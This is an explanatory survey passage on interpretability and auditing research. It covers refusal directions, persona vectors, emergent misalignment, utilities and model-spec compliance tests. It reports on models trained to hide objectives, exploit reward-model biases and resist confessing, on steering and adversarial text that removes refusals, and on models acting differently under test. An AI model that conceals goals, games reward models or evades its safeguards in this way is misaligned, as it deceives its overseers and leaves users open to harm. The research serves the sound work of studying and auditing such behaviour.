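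ARC refers readers to a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, on obstacles to its plans, including a 2025 post on low-probability estimation. Winer says much of what is now central to the programme came later, so such criticism may not address the current version. But specifying the question and the inputs is still difficult in that version.

Auditors also need a reason to trust an explanation that no person can read. ARC doesn't require the estimator to check its advice. In the train-and-explain version, the procedure that produces the explanation ensures accuracy only on average over many possible training runs. An outside auditor would therefore have to watch the training or trust the developer's word that it followed the procedure. ARC has considered requiring advice that the estimator can verify, but this would multiply the computation needed by roughly the size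 of the model, a factor of billions for a large language model.

Christiano separates ARC's programme into two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation takes little more work than training took to find the behaviour, and he puts the odds of that at less than even. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

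## Are a model's traits and values stored in a few internal directions?

ARC wants to explain a network's whole behaviour, and its clearest success is with untrained networks. Other researchers study trained chat models and look for a single number inside the model that rises and falls with one trait. They have found such numbers for refusal, malice and how closely a model keeps to its usual role as an assistant. Each number measures how far the model's activations lie along a fixed direction, which takes only a few thousand numbers to write down, even in a model with billions of weights.

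### Finding a direction and testing it

To find a direction for refusal, researchers collect harmful requests, which the model normally refuses, and harmless ones, which it answers. They run both sets through the model and record the activations x at one layer and one token position. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = (average of x over harmful requests) − (average of x over harmless requests).

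Features that vary in the same way within both sets cancel out, but an incidental difference between the sets remains in r. If the harmful requests are also shorter, for example, r will partly measure length.

Let r̂ be r scaled to length 1. The position of a new activation along the direction is s = r̂ · x, found by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Researchers can then alter the activation while the model runs. They either add the direction or remove it:

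adding: x becomes x + αr

removing: x becomes x − s r̂

Here α sets the strength. In a layer with only two neurons, for example, the averages might be (5, 1) and (1, 1). Then r is (4, 0) and r̂ is (1, 0), and an activation of (3, 7) has s = 3. Adding r changes the activation to (7, 7), while removing the direction changes it to (0, 7). If adding r makes the model refuse harmless requests, the direction is enough to cause refusal. If removing the direction makes the model stop refusing harmful requests, its refusals depended on that direction. Adding or subtracting a direction is called steering.

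### One direction for refusal, or several?

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 13 openly available chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and used 32 more of each to choose the best candidate. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. Removing the direction at every layer made them refuse far less often and produce unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse even harmless requests, such as one to list the benefits of yoga, which a model refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

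Activations in Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model have 8,192 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, the direction takes up about 16 kilobytes, and the model's weights take up more than eight million times as much. If refusal depended on one such direction, that direction would be a very short description of an important disposition.

Later work found more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched directly for directions that pass both tests, instead of subtracting averages. In every model they tried, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that control refusal, individually and in mixtures, although more of the mixtures worked poorly as the sets grew. Perpendicular directions can still interfere with one another, because removing one at an early layer may weaken another at a later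 layer. They therefore looked for directions whose strength stays the same at every layer when another is removed, and still found several. In a model with 2 billion weights, removing four of these together suppressed refusal at least as well as removing the direction found by subtracting averages.

Models also refuse for different reasons. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of questions too vague to answer and of tasks the model can't do. Pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any of the directions made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the balance between the two was much the same whichever direction was added. The choice of direction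 mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details.

When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals nearly disappeared, but the models still refused 30% to 50% of the vague or impossible requests. A single direction is therefore a better description of how to make a model refuse than of all the ways it refuses on its own.

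### From refusal to character

Researchers at Anthropic, led by Runjin Chen, extended the method to personality traits in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that their procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The procedure generates answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets is the trait's "persona vector". Developers can subtract the vector from the model's activations to suppress the trait, or track activations along it during a conversation to see whether the trait is becoming stronger.

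Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to predict what training would do. Let D be a set of training examples, each with a prompt and an answer. For a given trait, they computed

Δ = (average s on the answers in D) − (average s on the model's own answers to the same prompts).

A large positive Δ for flattery means that the examples are more flattering than the model, so training on them should make it more flattering. Chen and colleagues reported that this measure helped predict changes in a trait and identify the individual examples responsible. Their main tests used two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and a few traits named in advance. The prediction takes little compute for anyone who has the data and the model, but it covers only traits that someone thought to look for.

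### A narrow lesson with broad effects

The most striking evidence that models have shared internal directions for character comes from an unexpected result of fine-tuning. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that they saw misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

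A rank-one change to the weights can be enough to produce this effect. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for a matching direction in the activations by subtracting a misaligned model's average activation on good answers from its average on bad ones. Adding this direction to the original model made it misaligned, and removing the same direction from several differently trained models made them better behaved.

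Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They also produced it in a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding incorrect answers instead of showing it examples. To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each one. Of these, ten features stood out.

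The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature, which was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text. Villains and cynics are more likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens those characters, who also do other bad things. This would explain why fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad advice changes the model's behaviour so widely. It would also make the change easy to summarise, since "answers like a villain" would describe its responses to many prompts.

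The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Measurable misalignment appeared only when a quarter of the health examples, or three-quarters of the code examples, were bad. The feature was also more active in versions of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests than in models that hadn't. The cheating models showed no misalignment on the main test, but they were more deceptive on other tests.

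However, no single feature reproduced the full behaviour of any fine-tuned model. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. Models trained on different bad advice had different mixtures of faults.

### Replications in 2026

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. After fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of test questions. From the features that had changed most, the researchers chose about 30 per model whose labels looked relevant. A fifth of these caused misalignment when added to a well-behaved model. The most effective, in Google's Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned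 answers 62% of the time, far more often than fine-tuning did.

For three of the models, Vetter and colleagues compared their chosen features with randomly picked ones that had also changed a lot. The table gives the average misalignment rate at each feature's best strength, counting only strengths at which the answers stayed mostly coherent:

| Model | Chosen features | Random features |
|---|:---:|:---:|
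| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

Random features almost never produced misalignment, so it isn't a general result of disturbing a model's activations. The averages for the chosen features are also low, because most of them had no effect and only a few had a large one.

Nadaf asked whether the directions exist before the harmful fine-tuning. He ran a 14-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family on the same answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, differences in the activations had to come from the description. He extracted four directions in each of four subject areas, and these sets overlapped about 650 times as much as random sets would.

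Removing the directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that fine-tuning strengthens something already present. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have blocked more than the spread of the bad behaviour. The study also covers only one model. In that model, flawed code didn't cause more misaligned answers than the same code presented as teaching material, though Betley and colleagues found that it did in GPT-4o.

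*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports the same effect in somewhat larger open models, with 32 billion weights. Their misaligned answers were rare but covered a broad range of subjects.

### The assistant axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied the character of ordinary chat models as released, rather than emergent misalignment, which researchers cause on purpose. It used three open models with 27, 32 and 70 billion weights. Each model answered 1,200 prompts in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester or ghost, and the researchers averaged its activations for each role. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the differences among the roles.

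The most important direction was very similar in all three models. It ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, and the models' normal manner was close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an assistant axis as the average activation during normal answers minus the average during role-play.

Moving a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to adopt another identity. One model, told to act as a debugger, normally gave its real name and maker, but after steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. Moving models towards the assistant end made them less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt asked them to play a harmful character.

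Models also move along the axis without any steering. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the assistant end when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away when the simulated user was in emotional distress or pressed the model about its nature. To limit this drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for s and raised any activation that fell below it. On prompts that used a character to obtain harmful answers, this cut them by nearly 60% without reducing the models' scores on tests of ability.

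A model's position on the axis still only roughly predicts its behaviour. It correlated only at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the next turn, so it accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation. A model playing an angel is about as far from the assistant character as one playing a demon, but the one playing the demon gives more harmful answers. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its usual character but not which character it has moved towards, which also matters for predicting what it will do.

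### Directions the model may not use

Steering can change a model's behaviour through a quantity the model does not normally use. For example, a model might refuse whenever a + b is greater than 1, where a measures how dangerous the request is and b is an internal quantity that is always zero on real text. Adding 2 to b makes the model refuse everything, so b passes the steering test even though it plays no part in the refusals users see. Removing b changes nothing, so removal is the more informative test of what causes those refusals.

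The experiments hint at this problem. Joad and colleagues could raise refusal equally well with directions that had little in common. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much fine-tuning had changed a feature and how well that feature worked for steering. In two of their models, the features that were best at causing misalignment did not consistently remove misalignment caused by fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues think that removal works best when a feature matches the mechanism that caused the misalignment.

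Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether text can weaken one of their independent refusal directions. They used an automated search to find text that would do this when added to a harmful request. The text it found weakened the direction, and the model complied in 36% of cases, about as often as when the researchers removed the direction by hand. But the search chose text specifically to weaken the direction, so the result doesn't show how much the direction matters on text that people normally write.

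Removing a direction can also give misleading results. If a model has several independent mechanisms for refusing, removing one may have little effect because the others take over. Nadaf also tried three ways of erasing his directions by editing the weights of models that were already misaligned, and the disposition remained each time. A direction can therefore control a trait in an experiment without being the only place the model stores it.

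### Are the test models too simple?

Much of this evidence comes from models that researchers trained to have one conspicuous fault. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) shows how unusual such models can be. It examines 33 of them, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts, some gave bad advice and one expressed a love of cats. The researchers ran each model and the one it was built from on 10,000 unrelated web texts, then averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens.

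This average difference contained a clear trace of the fine-tuning. When the researchers added it to the cat-loving model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began writing about cats. They then gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out the purpose of each model's training. The agent got the broad purpose right for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with each. An agent that could only chat with the models got 39% right, even with 50 exchanges.

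The trace probably appears because all the fine-tuning examples shared a subject. A model can do better on such examples by always shifting its activations towards that subject, even on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, and ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or none. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained models may be poor substitutes for models that acquire a trait during ordinary training.

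The training data that produces emergent misalignment is also unusual. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated their harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Wang and colleagues likewise found that human-written data produced misalignment in the standard GPT-4o only when the model's answers also became incoherent. They describe their study as a relatively easy case because they already knew what the fault was, could reproduce it at will, and compared models before and after brief training.

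None of this applies to refusal or the assistant axis, which researchers found in chat models that people use, so simple directions for character are not just a product of artificial training. But nobody has shown that a fault developers introduce by accident, over months of varied training, would be as easy to find as a trait trained in on purpose, such as a love of cats.

### What sets the switch?

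When a direction works as a switch for a disposition, the path from situation to action has two steps:

prompt → s → action.

For refusal, the second step might be a very short rule, such as "refuse if s is above a certain threshold". The first step still involves all the weights in the layers below, so a person who has r but not the model can't calculate s for any prompt. A direction, like a rank-one change to the weights, is therefore short only as an addition to a model that one already has.

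There is evidence that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a direction for each. The harmfulness direction appeared at the end of the user's instruction, and the refusal direction appeared at the tokens just after it. Some prompts that tricked a model into complying lowered only the refusal signal, so the model still represented the request as harmful while answering it. Arditi and colleagues took their direction from the tokens after the instruction, and Joad and colleagues took theirs from just before the reply, so both studies concern refusal more than what triggers it.

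Someone who does have the model can still save computation by reading s instead of generating the answer. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and the answer would have 1,000. Reading s halfway up the model means running half the layers on 100 tokens, which takes as much computation as running all of them on 50. Producing the answer means running all the layers on about 1,100 tokens, which is 22 times as much work. If s predicted the answer reliably, this would be a shortcut of the kind that computational irreducibility rules out. But the auditor still has to supply the prompt, and learns nothing about prompts that nobody has tried.

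Describing the trigger conditions means predicting s, or the behaviour itself, from the situation. Lu and colleagues have made the most progress on this. They used a separate model with 0.6 billion weights to turn each user message into a list of numbers, then fitted a simple formula that used those numbers to predict where the chat model's next answer would fall on the assistant axis. The formula explained 53% to 77% of the variation, though the small model has at most a forty-fifth as many weights as the chat models. They also described in words which messages had the largest effects. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the models in their usual character, while emotional confessions and demands to describe inner experience moved them away from it.

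That is a partial description of a trigger, and some of it is readable. However, it predicts a position on the axis, which is only moderately related to harmful answers, and it comes from simulated conversations on four kinds of subject. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that the original model partly determines which questions bring out misalignment, but it doesn't provide a list of those questions.

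So far, researchers have mainly compressed the output side of dispositions, and even then a direction captures whether a model refuses or leaves its usual character better than it captures what the model does next. They have only partly compressed the trigger conditions. Suppose a model turns malicious only when a prompt contains a certain password. A persona vector could detect the change as soon as someone typed the password, before the model wrote a word, but the reading would look normal on every other prompt.

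## Can a short written description predict what a model will do?

Reading a direction requires running the model, but anyone can use a behavioural description, such as a few sentences or a short table of numbers, without running anything. The test of such a description is how often it predicts behaviour its writer hadn't seen.

### Utilities fitted to choices

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If a utility function fits a model's choices, a short list of numbers can replace a long list of choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such functions in 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, including "You receive a kayak" and a 10% fall in global poverty. In each prompt, they described two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually ran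 each prompt ten times and also swapped the order of the two outcomes.

Models don't always give the same answer, so the researchers treated each outcome's utility as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

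The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the fitted function has only 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome. Its accuracy on choices held back from the fitting rose steadily with the scale of the model. The largest models rarely made circular choices, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. They did so in less than 1% of triples, compared with the quarter expected from coin tosses. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted the same kind of function to newer models, with each fit covering one model and one subject area. All 28 fits predicted more than 85% of held-back choices.

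A summary like this can show a pattern that no single answer reveals. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's fitted utilities that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model may answer that it has no such preference if asked directly.

### Where the preferences shift

The order of the options can change the answer. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues think that always answering "A" is the model's way of expressing indifference, and counting such cases as an even split made the utilities fit better. But the utilities then give each option in that pair an even chance, while someone who knows that the model always answers "A" there can predict every answer.

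Small changes of wording mattered less. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors or put a long software log in front of them. Changing the model's job is a harder test. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries shifted with the deployment context (the setting in which a company uses the model). The study then compared 50 outcomes in five such contexts, with 122,500 answers per model, to test whether utilities and exchange rates also shift.

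The answers a model is allowed to give also matter. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), researchers used five wordings to ask models to rank 16 values, such as privacy and security, and some tests also allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends". They report that the method of asking affects how large the gap seems between the values a model states and those its choices reveal.

Asking a model for amounts is a stricter test than asking it to choose between options, because each amount has to be consistent with all the others. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements about a person's preferences, such as how much the person would pay for a flight or a hotel. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. The models were judging someone else's preferences rather than their own, so this doesn't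 contradict the earlier fits, but it does suggest that a utility function that fits A-or-B answers well may not fit answers to other kinds of question.

Auditors care most about whether the utilities predict anything beyond answers to questions about preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* gave models work to do, telling them that it was a competition entry and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if they won. The outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. If the utilities governed effort, models should have done better work for the outcomes they ranked highly. The study compared thousands of pairs of entries and reports a "utility-behavior gap",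 in which preferences failed to act as incentives. A table of utilities may therefore accurately describe how a model answers questions about its preferences but be a poor guide to how it performs tasks.

### Principles recovered from choices

Words can express conditions that a table of utilities can't, such as "prefer the shorter answer unless the user asks for detail". *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) extracts such principles from data in which somebody has repeatedly picked the better of two texts. It looks for the list of at most n principles with which a language model reproduces as many of the original choices as possible.

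Their program first shows a language model each pair of texts, along with which one was chosen, and asks for principles that might explain the choice. It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. It then tests each of these on all the pairs, recording whether it favours the chosen text, favours the other text or doesn't apply. Finally, it discards principles that don't help or that apply to less than 10% of the pairs, and keeps the best of the rest, usually five.

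The table gives the average agreement with the original choices:

| Choices to be explained | No principles | Five principles |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Invented tastes (cats, green, lemon ice cream) | 38% | 87% |
| Invented bad taste (false, useless, rude answers) | 0% | 84% |
| People's choices between chatbot answers | 73% | 68% |
| The same choices reversed | 27% | 66% |

The first two rows test the principles on the same 30 pairs used to write them, so these results may overstate how well the method works. The last two rows use 65 new pairs. When Findeis and colleagues repeated the reversed test with 324 new pairs, the principles raised agreement from 34% to 61%.

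The third row shows that a description is useful only to the extent that it improves on the predictions the reader would make without it. The language model could already predict roughly which answers people like, and giving it five principles made its predictions slightly worse. In the fourth row, the principles helped a lot, but reversing the model's unaided choices would have scored 72%, so the single instruction "choose the opposite" would have been both shorter and more accurate than the five principles.

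Findeis and colleagues also varied the number of principles used to describe the invented tastes. Agreement rose from 52% with one principle to 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. This is a small example of the curve Rao defined, in which accuracy rises as the description gets longer. Three rules had generated these choices, so a perfect search would have needed only three principles.

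Without testing and filtering, agreement on the invented tastes fell from 87% to 52%, about the same as guessing. But the filter also removes any principle that describes a rare situation, however serious. Findeis and colleagues also warn that several lists of principles may fit the same choices equally well, and that a good fit doesn't show that anyone used those principles. Their data came from people and invented rules, but an auditor could apply the method to a model's choices.

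### The developer's specification as a prediction

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are long published documents about how the companies' models should behave. OpenAI's Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Model Spec "a north star", so it is more an aim than a description. Researchers can still treat it as a prediction and count how often a model's behaviour matches it.

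*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against written specifications. One language model wrote test prompts for each statement in a specification, and another judged the answers. The highest average score was 84%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's specification.

Under pressure, models break even the rules that their developers mark as absolute. In *BMMS* (2026), GPT-4o violated 41.5% of the hard constraints in OpenAI's Model Spec, and a later OpenAI model violated 31.7%. Two models from other companies violated 22.0% and 23.2% of the same rules, so these rules described their behaviour better than that of the two OpenAI models. Every model in the study, including those from neither company, scored higher on Anthropic's document than on OpenAI's, so a high compliance score may partly reflect easier rules.

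Some failures come from the document itself. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had language models write over 410,000 requests that set one value against another. In one, a user wants a punchy paragraph with no caveats, promising the board that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Twelve models answered the requests, and the researchers scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. Three language models then judged, by majority vote, whether samples of the answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec.

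In a random sample of the requests, all five models passed on 76% and all five failed on 1.1%. Among requests where the models disagreed strongly with one another, all five passed on 18% and all five failed on 5.1%. In some of these cases the rules conflict. The Model Spec tells models to assume the user's best intentions and also to avoid enabling harm, so if a request for risky information might come from a genuine researcher, both answering and refusing break a rule.

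In other cases, the Model Spec allows more than one response. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others only refused, and the judges passed all five responses. Someone with only the Model Spec couldn't have predicted which models would suggest alternatives.

The judges often disagreed about what the rules require. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and one of the models wrote it. OpenAI's o3 judged this acceptable because the course contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the omissions broke the rule on factual accuracy. If careful readers apply a rule in opposite ways, they can't use it to make a definite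 prediction. But Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to be difficult, so these failure rates don't apply to everyday use.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* splits Anthropic's document into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's into 197 to make the predictions more definite, then tests each statement in long adversarial conversations. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should report how closely their models follow their specifications. These reports would provide the error rate each specification needs to serve as a description of the model's behaviour.

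### Values in real conversations

A description can also summarise what a model has been observed to do. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended more on judgement than on facts. Claude models labelled the values each answer expressed. For instance, if a user complained that their job didn't match their skills and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". Human reviewers found the labels accurate 98.8% of the time.

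The result was a list of 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). These five made up nearly 24% of all occurrences, while three-quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04% of the time. The overall pattern was very similar in a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

"Helpful, professional, transparent, clear and thorough" is a short and fairly accurate summary, but it would fit almost any competent assistant, and it doesn't predict how the model would resolve any of the trade-offs in the stress tests. Adding the conditions under which a behaviour appears makes the description more useful but also longer. For example, Claude disproportionately expressed "healthy boundaries" when giving relationship advice and "historical accuracy" when discussing controversial events.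 It strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, typically when someone wanted harmful or unethical content.

The rarest labels may matter most to an auditor. Values such as "dominance" and "amorality" mostly appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30 of the 308,210 conversations studied. Huang and colleagues used these labels to find possible jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. A summary of the common values would have left these labels out. The method also needs records of real use, so it can't assess a model before release. Claude may also be inclined to see helpfulness when it labels its own answers.

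### Can a reader predict the next answer?

The summaries so far have come from researchers or developers, but a model can also describe itself by explaining an answer it has just given. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) describes a way to test whether such an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. Suppose a model says that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader. With longer texts, nobody can predict the exact words, but an explanation can still narrow down what the text will contain.

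A reader may also guess correctly without any help. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore asks for two predictions of the answer to a new question x′:

first prediction = P(x, y, x′)

second prediction = P(x, y, e, x′).

Here P is the person or program making the prediction, x is the original question, y is the model's answer, and e is the explanation. The explanation is useful if the second prediction is right more often than the first. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs a similar two-phase test with both people and language models as predictors.

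*Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined mistakes and odd behaviour on open-ended prompts. Five language models of very different ability tried to predict the answers of two Qwen models, and did no better when given the Qwen models' explanations of themselves. The researchers then trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weaker predictors, but they were confident, specific and often wrong, so the stronger predictors did worse with them than with no explanation.

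The same comparison works for any description, whoever wrote it. For example, an auditor could ask people to predict a model's answers before and after reading its specification. The third row of the table on recovered principles shows what is in effect a test of this kind, which the description failed.

### The hundredth case

Suppose an auditor writes, "This assistant gives an honest opinion of people's work", and tests this description on 10,000 new conversations in which users ask for an opinion of their work. The description is correct in 9,900 of them. If the auditor chose the conversations at random, the description's accuracy across all such conversations is almost certainly between 98.7% and 99.3%.

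The 100 errors could be scattered across many kinds of conversation, with the model praising a dull poem in one and a clumsy essay in another. Or they could all come from 125 conversations in which the user was about to put their savings into a business, with the model praising a bad plan in 100 of them. The sentence would then be wrong in four out of five of those conversations. Adding "except when the user is about to invest their savings" would reduce the errors from 100 to 25 but raise overall accuracy only from 99% to 99.75%. The exception applies to 1.25% of conversations, so a filter like that of Findeis and colleagues would discard it.

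Suppose a bank puts the same model into an app for new business owners, where half the conversations are of this kind. The original sentence is now right only 60% of the time, although the model hasn't changed.

The 99% score was estimated from a random sample, so it holds for new cases from the same source, provided that nobody used the test cases to write the description. But if 5% of real use is of a kind that the tests never sampled, overall accuracy could be as low as about 94%, because the description might be wrong about all of that 5%.

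Before trusting a summary outside the conditions it was tested in, an auditor has to vary those conditions on purpose and see when the summary still holds. GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar when prompts were translated or contained typing errors, but that isn't evidence that they would stay similar if the model were given a new job, or that they predict how hard it works. For rare situations with high stakes, the auditor should collect enough examples of each to measure its error rate, and report that rate separately. None of these checks covers a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

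## What have audits found, and did knowledge of the internals help?

Auditors usually start with an unfamiliar model and no list of suspected faults. If they find nothing, they can't tell whether the model is sound or their methods are poor. Researchers therefore test auditing methods by planting a fault in a model without telling the auditors what it is.

### One objective behind many habits

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which four teams of researchers investigated a model with a secret objective. Reward models are programs that score answers during fine-tuning so that people don't have to rate every one, and they have systematic biases. *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* explains that Marks and his colleagues trained their model to exploit these biases and to conceal that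 it was doing so.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about the biases, which number 52 in the version Anthropic later released for others to study. They then trained it to exploit some of the biases, and finally to hide its objective when questioned. The finished model also exploited biases it had only read about, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

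Those habits, such as recommending bottled water too often, look unrelated to an auditor. A full list would be long, but the sentence "the model does whatever it expects reward models to score highly" covers all of them, including those the auditor hasn't seen. The auditors in the game were in effect searching for that short description.

Three of the four teams found it. They had the model's weights and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and unusual prompts. One such prompt makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. A model that has learned to hide something when answering as an assistant may still reveal it when writing as a user. The team that failed could only converse with the model. Access clearly mattered, but the successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which made the difference.

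### Agents as auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human players with AI agents, which can start fresh any number of times. Their first agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect the habit with bottled water, which it then confirmed by questioning the model.

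A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to stick with an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If each run independently had a 13% chance of success, at least one run in a group of four would succeed 43% of the time, so much of the gain may come simply from extra attempts.

Bricken and colleagues report that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning the game. But they developed and tested the agent on the same game, so its success rate elsewhere could be lower.

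Their other two agents studied behaviour. One received a description of a behaviour and wrote a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved subtle or rare behaviours. The other agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and looked for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many transcripts it flagged.

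### Fifty-six models with something to hide

One hidden objective is too few to compare auditing methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some always flatter the user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treat everyone else normally.

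The researchers trained four models to have each behaviour, two on example conversations and two on documents describing it. They then trained all the models not to confess. In the milder form of this training, models imitated answers that revealed nothing. The stronger form also penalised confessions.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. This standard is generous, because a real auditor who reported one real fault and nine false ones would leave most of the work undone.

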